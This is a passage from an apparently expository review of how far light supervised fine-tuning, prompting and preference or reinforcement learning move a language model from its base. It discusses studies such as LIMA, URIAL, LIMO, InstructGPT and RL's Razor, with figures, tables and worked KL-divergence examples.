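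Two further experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few added examples can improve a specific skill. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers added 30 conversations and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In the other experiment, they added six examples with unusual formatting requirements, and the model became much better at answering questions that specified a structure. It could write a marketing plan with the requested headings, although none of the examples was a marketing plan.

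Zhou and colleagues see these gains as a sign that the abilities were already in the base model. That is plausible, since 30 dialogues seem too few to teach conversation from nothing. But the original thousand examples had not been enough, and each gap needed its own examples. A general assistant may have many such gaps. The researchers also say that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up, and that LIMA is less robust than commercial products.

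### Few examples, many passes

Zhou and colleagues did not measure the distance between LIMA and its base, by KL divergence or any other metric, although people often take LIMA as evidence that light SFT barely changes a model.

The number of training examples is a poor measure of how far fine-tuning moves a model from its base. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 passes over 1,000 examples, then used 50 held-out prompts to choose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes. With 32 examples per update, that version had received roughly 160 to 310 updates, or 5,000 to 10,000 example presentations. One pass over 10,000 different examples would involve as many updates as ten passes over 1,000. A small dataset limits the variety of the training material, but the number and size of the updates determine how far training can move the model. LIMA's total was still far below the 204,000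 presentations in InstructGPT's supervised stage, so it may well have moved less.

An appendix to the LIMA paper contains indirect evidence. Zhou and colleagues tracked the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. As training continued, perplexity rose, which normally signals overfitting, but ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers rose too. The same happened with smaller models and other mixtures of data, so Zhou and colleagues chose the final model by hand.

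A simple example shows how perplexity and answer quality can rise together. Suppose people begin good answers with one of two words, equally often. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 at that point. If training raises one probability to 0.99 and lowers the other to 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 10, although every answer the model writes may still be good. The model has become worse at predicting the range of what people write, but that matters little to someone reading a single answer.

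Rising perplexity means that LIMA's distribution was moving away from that of human answers on Stack Exchange. Like the supervised loss, perplexity does not measure the distance from the base model, but its rise shows that LIMA's distribution was still changing after its predictions of unseen answers had begun to get worse. The answers LIMA generated improved during the same training passes.

### A prompt in place of training

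If alignment only brings out what the base model has already learned, it might not require training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with URIAL, a fixed prompt placed before every question. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and contains general instructions and three sample exchanges. The sample answers are written in the style of a commercial assistant. They greet the user, list numbered points where appropriate, and end with a summary or an offer of more help. One politely declines to suggest ways of torturing a friend who stole money.

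URIAL doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model remains identical to its base. The base model continues a document in which an assistant has been answering questions well. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded answers to 1,000 test prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's average from 2.90 with a plain template to 4.33, while the official chat version, trained with RLHF, scored 4.47. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B. Lin and colleagues inferred that SFT and RLHF may matter less when the base model is good, though they expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents would still need training.

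They also compared base and aligned models token by token. The aligned model writes an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, the base model receives the question and the answer so far, and ranks every possible next token. A position is unshifted if the base model ranks the aligned model's token first, marginal if it ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 per cent marginal and 7.8 per cent shifted.

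Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of base and aligned models, including two pairs aligned with SFT alone, and found that between 5 and 8 per cent of tokens were shifted. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Hello", "However" and "cannot", while names and facts mostly fell at unshifted positions. The KL divergence between the base and aligned models fell as an answer went on.

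This is the most direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis so far, but it is weaker evidence that the models are close. At every position, the base model sees the aligned model's text so far, so it benefits from every earlier choice and never has to write its own answer. If agreement at each position were independent, a base model that agreed 77.7 per cent of the time would reproduce a 50-token answer about three times in a million. Independence is a crude assumption, but the calculation shows how two models can agree at most positions and still write entirely different responses.

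A model could also become far more predictable without any token changing rank. Suppose the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 over several tokens, while the aligned model gives the same token 0.99 and shrinks the others in proportion. Lin and colleagues' method, which compares ranks, counts the position as unshifted, although the KL divergence from the aligned model to the base is about 0.86 nats.

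### How well the prompt holds up

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models, including the unreleased base version of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each reply out of 10. The official assistant had the higher average in all nine pairs they compared. Four of the pairs show the pattern:

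| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, official | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the official assistants on first replies only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-reply score of the 70-billion-parameter base model with URIAL rose by 0.1 points, while the official assistant's rose by 1.6. This goes against the idea that better base models need less post-training. It doesn't show which part of post-training made the difference, because the official models had more supervised data than a light recipe and, in many cases, preference training as well.

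Adding two-turn examples to the prompt partly fixes the weak second replies. The original URIAL prompt contains only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended its examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the follow-up rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the official version. They also tried up to several dozen good examples in the prompt, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

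Some of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues generated text, always taking the most probable token and penalising repetition. With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, the base model's answers got much worse, while the official assistant's stayed good. So the base model's most likely answer is often decent, but much of its probability is on worse ones. Fine-tuning removes much of that probability, but tests that use only the most likely token mostly don't show this change.

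Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and SFT on the same data, using from 3 to 4,000 examples. When the examples were good, the two methods scored almost the same on first replies, but SFT was clearly better on follow-ups. Lightly tuning the parameters therefore has an advantage over changing only the prompt, even with the same few examples.

### Following instructions without learning to

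Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and removed the instructions from the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the LIMA responses alone and compared it with a version trained on LIMA's full instruction-response pairs. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two responses. The model trained on responses alone won 43.3 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean the two were evenly matched. The base model won 2.4 per cent.

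The base model must therefore already be able to match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by giving models an instruction with two good responses, one of which belonged to a different instruction. The base model gave the right response a higher probability 80.4 per cent of the time, and the instruction-tuned model 77.4 per cent. The base model still doesn't tend to write good responses of any kind, because other continuations are more probable. Training on responses alone, without the instructions, makes good responses more probable.

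Next they trained models on one narrow task each. Llama 2 7B won 22.9 per cent of comparisons when trained on 571 poems and 23.7 per cent when trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems. These models gave ordinary answers to requests unlike their training data, though the one trained on mathematics kept ending its answers with four hash signs and a number. But the model trained on 1,000 chess games answered nearly everything with chess moves, including a question about how US states got their names, and won only 2.1 per cent of comparisons. It lost almost all of its useful behaviour after a thousand examples, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small dataset means a small change.

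Their last experiment used no training. They wrote three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities at each token: make it more likely to stop as the answer grows longer, discourage words it has already used, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. The result is

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × exp( s(w, x) ) / Z

where s is the total score the rules give to token w after text x, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same form as the optimum of the RLHF objective with β = 1, except that it applies to one token at a time and people wrote the scores by hand. A score of 4 multiplies a token's weight by about 55. The adjusted model won 24.4 per cent of comparisons, and removing any one rule cut this to between 10 and 16 per cent.

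So a very simple change can make a base model follow instructions passably. The modified model still lost about three comparisons in four to a small model trained on LIMA's data, so the rules don't account for everything that even light SFT adds. Hewitt and colleagues also caution against reading too much into the token analysis of Lin and colleagues. They point out that the 22.3 per cent of tokens that change "is not negligible", and that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, with the strong engine's advantage coming from the other 5 per cent.

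The base models may also have already seen instructions and answers in pre-training, which would make it less surprising that light fine-tuning can turn them into assistants. To check this, Hewitt and colleagues repeated the experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included such data, and found similar results. The doubt is stronger for recent base models such as Olmo 3's, whose developers included it on purpose.

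### A thousand examples of reasoning

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the claim from style to mathematical reasoning. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 817 problems with long worked solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, rose from 16.5 to 57.1 per cent. The same starting model reached 50.2 per cent after training on 114,000 examples from one public dataset and fell to 6.5 per cent after training on 100,000 from another. Ye and colleagues argue that the model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and that a few good solutions showed it how to use that knowledge.

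LIMO's other experiments also support the emphasis on quality. The researchers sorted solutions to 500 problems into five grades by how well each solution explained and checked its steps. Models trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than models trained on the worst. Training on harder problems also helped, by about 16 points. An older Qwen1.5 model of the same size, trained on LIMO's data, scored only 10.0 per cent. This result fits their explanation, because the older model had seen less mathematical text in pre-training, and the text was of lower quality.

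But LIMO is not light SFT of a base model, because Ye and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developers had already post-trained. The older model was also a chat version, so differences in post-training could explain part of the gap between them. To build the examples, Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of problems by testing them on other models. They drew solutions from several sources, including DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. They describe reinforcement learning as a resource-intensive search for good reasoning and LIMO as a direct way of constructing it, but the R1 solutions came from a model that had already been through that search. LIMO's examples could also be long, up to 16,384 tokens each, while LIMA's averaged about 750.

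*s1* (2025) took a similar approach, cutting a collection of 59,000 reasoning examples to 1,000. It also introduced "simple test-time scaling", a way to control how long a model reasons. Developers can cut the reasoning off at a maximum length, or add the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop. Accuracy then appears to grow with the length of the reasoning, as it does for models trained by reinforcement learning. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of this growth came from the cut-off. A tight limit lowers accuracy, and relaxing it only restores what the model could already do. Models such as R1, which learned to reason for longer during reinforcement learning, exceed their earlier peak accuracy when they do so. In this respect, imitating a reasoning model's output did not reproduce what that model had learned from reinforcement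 learning.

Later work disagrees about how much data reasoning needs. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) concludes that the size of the SFT dataset still matters despite the results of LIMO and *s1*, although more data did not solve the hardest problems. Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested datasets ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, starting from a base model specialised in mathematics. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) finds that structure and quality matter more than scale, and that adding data sometimes lowers performance.

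Part of the disagreement may come from the starting models. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), performance on AIME stopped improving after about 1,000 examples, but the model was a distilled version of R1 that could already reason at length, so it had less to learn than a base model. In the same experiments, the model learned more from its own solutions than from those of the full R1, a much stronger model. R1's solutions differed in notation and level of detail, so the smaller model had to learn a new style as well as better mathematics.

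## The view that preference training does what demonstrations cannot

Light SFT shows a model only good answers. Defenders of preference training accept that this achieves a lot, but argue that comparisons between answers provide information that good answers alone do not.

### People can judge answers they could not write

A contractor who cannot write a good sonnet may still know which of two sonnets is better. Training on the contractor's demonstrations limits a model to roughly what the contractor can write, but training on comparisons can improve it beyond that, provided the model sometimes writes something better and the contractor recognizes it.

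*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why the strongest results come from reinforcement learning with a reward model. In theory, training the language model directly on the comparisons should work at least as well, because a reward model cannot contain more information than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the language model during training adds none. The best supported of the explanations the paper examines is that recognising a good answer is often simpler than producing one. The reward model learns the simple rule from the data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among the language models that do well by that rule. The advantage should shrink on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one.

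This explains why a reward model helps once developers have comparisons. It is less useful for deciding whether to collect comparisons or demonstrations in the first place. Price doesn't settle that choice either, since *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written response and $0.67 for a human comparison. The argument therefore depends on people judging responses well, and InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed with each other.

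### What the supervised loss misses

*Balancing the Budget* includes a school mathematics problem about the price of a pair of boots. Two pairs of heels cost $33 and $66, and together they cost $5 less than the boots. After training on 1,000 worked solutions, a Llama model correctly added the heel prices to get $99, but then subtracted 5 instead of adding it and answered $94. The supervised loss gives the plus or minus sign no special weight, so a model can imitate nearly every token of a good solution and still get the answer wrong. A grader, however, marks the whole solution wrong. Lambert describes this as the difference between training on tokens and training on responses.

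SFT also trains a model to copy everything in a demonstration, including clumsy phrasing and mistakes, and penalises it for wording an equally good answer differently. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, calls this the most intuitive argument for reinforcement learning, but doesn't find it very convincing because SFT works well in practice. LIMA addressed the copying problem by choosing responses whose style was worth copying. Preference training can also teach unwanted features. Lambert mentions the known problem of length bias, in which RLHF favours longer answers.

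Another complaint is that demonstrations never show the model its own mistakes. During SFT the model always continues someone else's good text, but in use it continues its own. If it has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each of 200 steps, it finishes without one only 13 per cent of the time, and after the first mistake it is continuing text unlike the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning covers such text because the model trains on responses it wrote itself. This is therefore an argument for on-policy data, and it doesn't support DPO on pairs of responses written by other models, which is what Olmo 3 uses.

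Goldberg finds a related argument from learning theory more persuasive. A teacher who only supplies correct examples can mislead a learner by leaving some out. If the learner can propose answers and be told when they are wrong, a truthful teacher can't mislead it in this way.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Goldberg's main argument comes from a talk by John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers at OpenAI. If a model is trained on the correct answer to a factual question and has already stored that fact, it learns to answer from its stored facts. If it hasn't stored the fact, it may memorise that one answer, which does little good, or it may learn more generally to give confident answers without any basis. Developers can't easily tell which facts the model has stored. Goldberg concludes that truthful answers require reinforcement learning, which gives invented answers low scores.

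Whether it does so depends on the scoring. Say a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 2. A model that is right with probability p gains on average

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

by answering, so it should answer only when p is above two-thirds. Under the usual scoring in RLVR, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, answering never does worse than abstaining, and the same algorithm encourages guessing. Goldberg also points out that a model which never says "I don't know" gives reinforcement learning nothing to reward, so some SFT may have to come first.

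Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the supervised half of the argument on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They sampled 170 answers to each factual question, using ten prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

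The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had become worse. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same for unknown facts. When half the dataset is unknown, the formula predicts that learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and measured accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent. Training on unknown facts alone did far more damage. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 96 per cent at the best stopping point to 56 per cent after 50 passes.

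The harm grows with repetition, which matters for light SFT because light recipes pass over a small dataset many times. But Gekhman and colleagues also found supervised remedies. They tried stopping early, filtering out unknown facts, and replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". With the last method, at the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43 to 36 per cent and wrong answers from 57 to 22 per cent. That is a good trade for many uses, and it contradicts the claim that only reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain. But developers must first find out what the model knows, which takes 170 samples a question, and the method was built for short factual answers.

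The experiment had no reinforcement learning arm, so it can't show that RLHF avoids the problem. It used one model and treated wrong answers as a proxy for invented ones. The mechanism is also open to dispute. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. On that account, the errors come from new facts appearing in answers to other questions rather than from a general tendency to guess.

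A reader commenting on Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT's supervised models made things up less often than its RLHF models. Another replied that this was true only at the largest size, and by a small margin. The measurement doesn't directly test Schulman's argument, which is about facts the model has to recall, because it covered tasks such as summarisation, where the facts are in the prompt.

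### Contractors' preferences for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF on the same base models, GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors judged responses to prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. RLHF did best, followed by SFT, GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and plain GPT-3. The contractors preferred the outputs of the RLHF models, called InstructGPT, to GPT-3's at every size. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

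InstructGPT won 73.4 per cent of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward about one point higher. Contractors who had produced no training data ranked the models in much the same way, so the result did not come only from fitting the trainers' tastes.

This is much better evidence for RLHF than LIMA's narrow win over DaVinci003 is against it, because the starting model is fixed. It shows that adding a preference stage to SFT made a large difference in 2022. It doesn't show that comparisons were the best use of the contractors' time, because the RLHF models were trained on rankings as well as demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues did not test what the same effort would have achieved if spent on more demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also took about 12 times as much computing as SFT, though under 2 per cent of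 what pre-training used.

One result from the same experiments favours small, well-chosen datasets. GPT-3 models trained on roughly a million examples from public collections of language tasks did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations.

### Copying ChatGPT's style without its accuracy

Human raters can reward the wrong thing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had shared online. On 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of an imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

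Benchmark results were different. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

General imitation made the models less accurate while making them look much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13 per cent of the time, the most heavily trained model 81 per cent, and a second sample from ChatGPT 83 per cent. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that part of the lost accuracy comes from a mismatch between conversational training data and the short answers the benchmarks require.

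The narrow dataset did help, although it probably contained facts that LLaMA lacked. That fits the findings of Gekhman and colleagues, because the imitation models trained for a single pass, which was long enough to benefit from familiar facts but probably too short to learn many unfamiliar ones.

Defenders of RLHF can cite this study as evidence that SFT on a stronger model's answers may transfer their style but not their substance. But Gudibande and colleagues trained no model with RLHF, and say it might have improved their results. They conclude that developers should build better base models, because fine-tuning mainly helps a model extract knowledge it already has. That is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their results also weaken the argument that judging answers is easier than writing them. If crowd workers choose confident answers without noticing the errors, a reward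 model fitted to their choices will learn to favor confident answers even when they are wrong.

### How to divide a fixed budget

*Balancing the Budget* examines how a developer with a fixed data budget should divide it between demonstrations and comparisons, a question InstructGPT left open. Raghavendra and colleagues ran over 1,000 fine-tuning experiments, mainly on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with smaller models of 1 to 3 billion parameters as a check. They trained separately for each of four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of each budget, and the rest was preference pairs for DPO.

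In their main results, they assume that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same, but they also simulate demonstration-to-pair cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Generating the mathematics data with GPT-4o cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per pair, a ratio of about 2:1. They estimate that the ratio for human work lies between 2:1 and 1:1.

With budgets below about 1,000 examples, spending everything on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture worked best, often with three preference pairs for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs did as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. Changing the prices mostly left this pattern intact, although SFT alone was also the better choice when a demonstration cost much less than a pair.

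Both sides are partly right. Light SFT is the best use of a small budget, but a developer who already has about a thousand demonstrations usually gains more from adding comparisons than from adding more demonstrations. In mathematics, though, even the best mixture of demonstrations and comparisons improved only modestly on SFT alone.

Preference training straight from the base model, without demonstrations, brought little or no improvement to the smaller models. The larger models eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. Using under 10 per cent of the budget for SFT before preference training raised performance on tasks such as mathematics by 15 to 20 per cent.

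To see why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers to mathematics problems from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The base model often gave an answer with no working. After training on 10,000 preference pairs, it attempted some reasoning but rarely kept to the required format and tended to ramble. In one problem about the cost of boots, it repeated the same line until the answer ended. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs, it set out the steps properly and solved the boots problem correctly.

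The reference model for DPO was the base, and step-by-step solutions were far from what the base usually wrote. The penalty for moving away from the base therefore held the model back, and weakening it improved the mathematics scores slightly. Raghavendra explains in a summary of the research that a little SFT teaches the model the style of reasoning, so the weaker signal from preferences can then improve accuracy.

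The experiment probably exaggerates the need for SFT. The mathematics pairs came from a Llama model that had already trained on 1,000 worked solutions, so they resembled what the model would write after SFT rather than what the base would write. Reinforcement learning on a model's own responses avoids this mismatch, and Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that recent reasoning models have improved without SFT. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) found that DPO without prior SFT could match SFT when the preference pairs closely paralleled the supervised task. The models were only the size of GPT-2, and adding DPO after strong SFT brought small gains that varied by task.

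*Balancing the Budget* also doesn't test reinforcement learning itself, because it uses DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. It covers only models under 10 billion parameters and trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers.

A more direct test would compare three general assistants built from one base model: one with light SFT, one with full SFT, and one with full SFT followed by preference training. Such a comparison is hard to find. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) comes close. It applies the same DPO data to versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT on three instruction datasets, but it has no light SFT model.

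### Supervised training on filtered samples

Advocates of light tuning can accept most of these arguments and still avoid reinforcement learning. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model or an automatic check picks the best, and the model trains on those with the ordinary supervised loss. The training text is in the model's own words and draws mostly on facts it already has. The reward model brings in human judgement. Selection removes bad responses from the data, but the model never trains directly against them.

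This kind of training aims at a target close to the starting model. If the reward model picks the best of n responses, the KL divergence of the winners from the original model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of n samples, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence from the original model of 1.84 nats when n = 16, whereas the RLHF runs of Bai and colleagues could approach 100. The formula covers only the selected samples, and a model trained on them can end up further from the original after many passes over a small set.

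When answers can be checked automatically, the filter keeps every right answer, so its target is the one that penalised reinforcement learning approaches as β shrinks. The two methods differ in how they reach that target. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, one round of filtering finds hardly any examples to train on. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling as the model improves, so solutions that were rare at the start can become common enough to learn from.

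The experimental support is indirect. The low divergence of best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments is encouraging, but best-of-n involves no training and requires generating n responses to every prompt. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on a model's own text left it more factual than fine-tuning on text written with the help of retrieved documents. The *Hint Tuning* result also favours training on a model's own samples. None of these experiments measured how much of RLHF's advantage with human judges can be recovered by filtered SFT.

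Even if fine-tuning on filtered responses recovered all of the gain from preference training, developers would still need preference comparisons to train the reward model that filters the responses. A thousand filtered responses would count as light SFT, but the reward model might have required rankings for tens of thousands of prompts, as InstructGPT's did.

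## Which method moves the model further: supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

Experiments that measure both methods mostly show that when the reward is a simple check for a right answer, reinforcement learning tends to end closer to its starting point than supervised training that reaches the same score. Critics of long pipelines treat reinforcement learning as the stage that pulls a model away from its base, which these results mostly contradict. It is much less certain that the results hold for RLHF with a learned reward model, or against SFT on only a thousand examples.

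### Less forgetting at the same score

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on three new tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same prompts. For the language models, reinforcement learning used GRPO, which scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, as Olmo 3's method does. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there was no KL penalty.

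SFT needs answers as well as prompts. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1 and kept one that reached the right answer. This gave them solutions to 96 per cent of the problems. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and another robot model supplied successful movements for the can task.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, because comparing one run of each method would mostly have compared their learning rates. They then compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between performance on the new task and on old ones. For the language models, the old tasks were six standard benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For the robot, the old tasks were opening and closing drawers.

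With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as the new-task score rose. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar new-task scores only with a considerable loss of old ability. The loss was worst in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the trade-off looked the same.

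Benchmark scores can also fall because a model has learned a new answer format. To check for deeper changes, the researchers compared each model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar new-task accuracy scored 0.56. Wikipedia text has little to do with any of the new tasks, so a new answer format is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

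### Forgetting follows the divergence on the new task

Training language models to completion hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a toy problem. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different distributions of answers are therefore equally good, as with most requests to a language model. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how much worse it became at that.

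One SFT version taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning accepted any digit with the right parity. At a given accuracy, the methods caused different amounts of forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence from the starting network to the tuned one, measured on the digit task, all the results fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.96). The fit was looser in the language models (R² = 0.71).

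If the relationship holds more widely, it is useful because a developer can measure the divergence on the new task's prompts without knowing which of the model's old abilities are at risk.

Other measures of change predicted forgetting in the toy task less well:

| What changed | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs, KL from start to tuned | 0.96 |
| Outputs, KL from tuned to start | 0.93 |
| Outputs, total variation distance | 0.80 |
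| Internal activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues emphasise the order of the KL divergence in the top row, but the reverse order predicts forgetting nearly as well. Whether a measure uses outputs or weights matters more. Some runs changed the weights a lot without causing forgetting, while others caused forgetting with only a small change.

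This correlation could arise even if divergence didn't cause the forgetting, so the researchers tested a prediction. If divergence does cause it, SFT should forget less than reinforcement learning whenever its training answers are closer to the model's existing outputs. In the toy task, they could calculate the closest possible target, which keeps the starting network's probabilities for the correct digits and rescales them to sum to one. SFT on labels drawn from this oracle distribution preserved more of the clothing task than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning produced the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

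How much SFT makes a model forget therefore depends on how far the training answers are from the model's own, not on the supervised loss itself. However, the oracle result comes only from the toy problem, and for open-ended text nobody can list all the good answers and calculate the closest target. Shenfeld and colleagues also do not explain why a shift on one task should disturb another.

### Whose responses the model trains on

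Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways. The model trains on responses it wrote itself, and it trains against the bad ones as well as towards the good ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Trains only on right answers | Also trains against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's own responses** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
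| **Responses from elsewhere** | SFT | SimPO |

In 1–0 Reinforce, the model generates responses and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The wrong answers used for SimPO here came from an external model.

The results depended on whether a method used the model's own responses, and negative examples made little difference. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. At the same accuracy, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which used the model's own responses, had moved it much less in KL divergence and preserved more of its old abilities. Lai and colleagues, who found at about the same time that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, had attributed this to negative examples. The four-way test is good evidence against that explanation, although it covers one task and one small model.

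Both SFT and preference training can use either the model's own samples or text from other sources. 1–0 Reinforce is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step, so advocates of light tuning could get much of the benefit without an elaborate reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO on pairs written by other models, as in Olmo 3, is a form of preference optimisation, but it probably moves a model more like SFT does.

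### The theorem, with an example

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Only A and B are right. The table shows three models that are always right, and the KL divergence from each one to the starting model.

| | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
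| Start, conditioned on being right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Imitating a teacher who always answers A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Imitating a teacher who always answers B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

The conditioned model keeps A three times as likely as B, as it was before. No model that is always right can be closer to the start. For any distribution q over the right answers,

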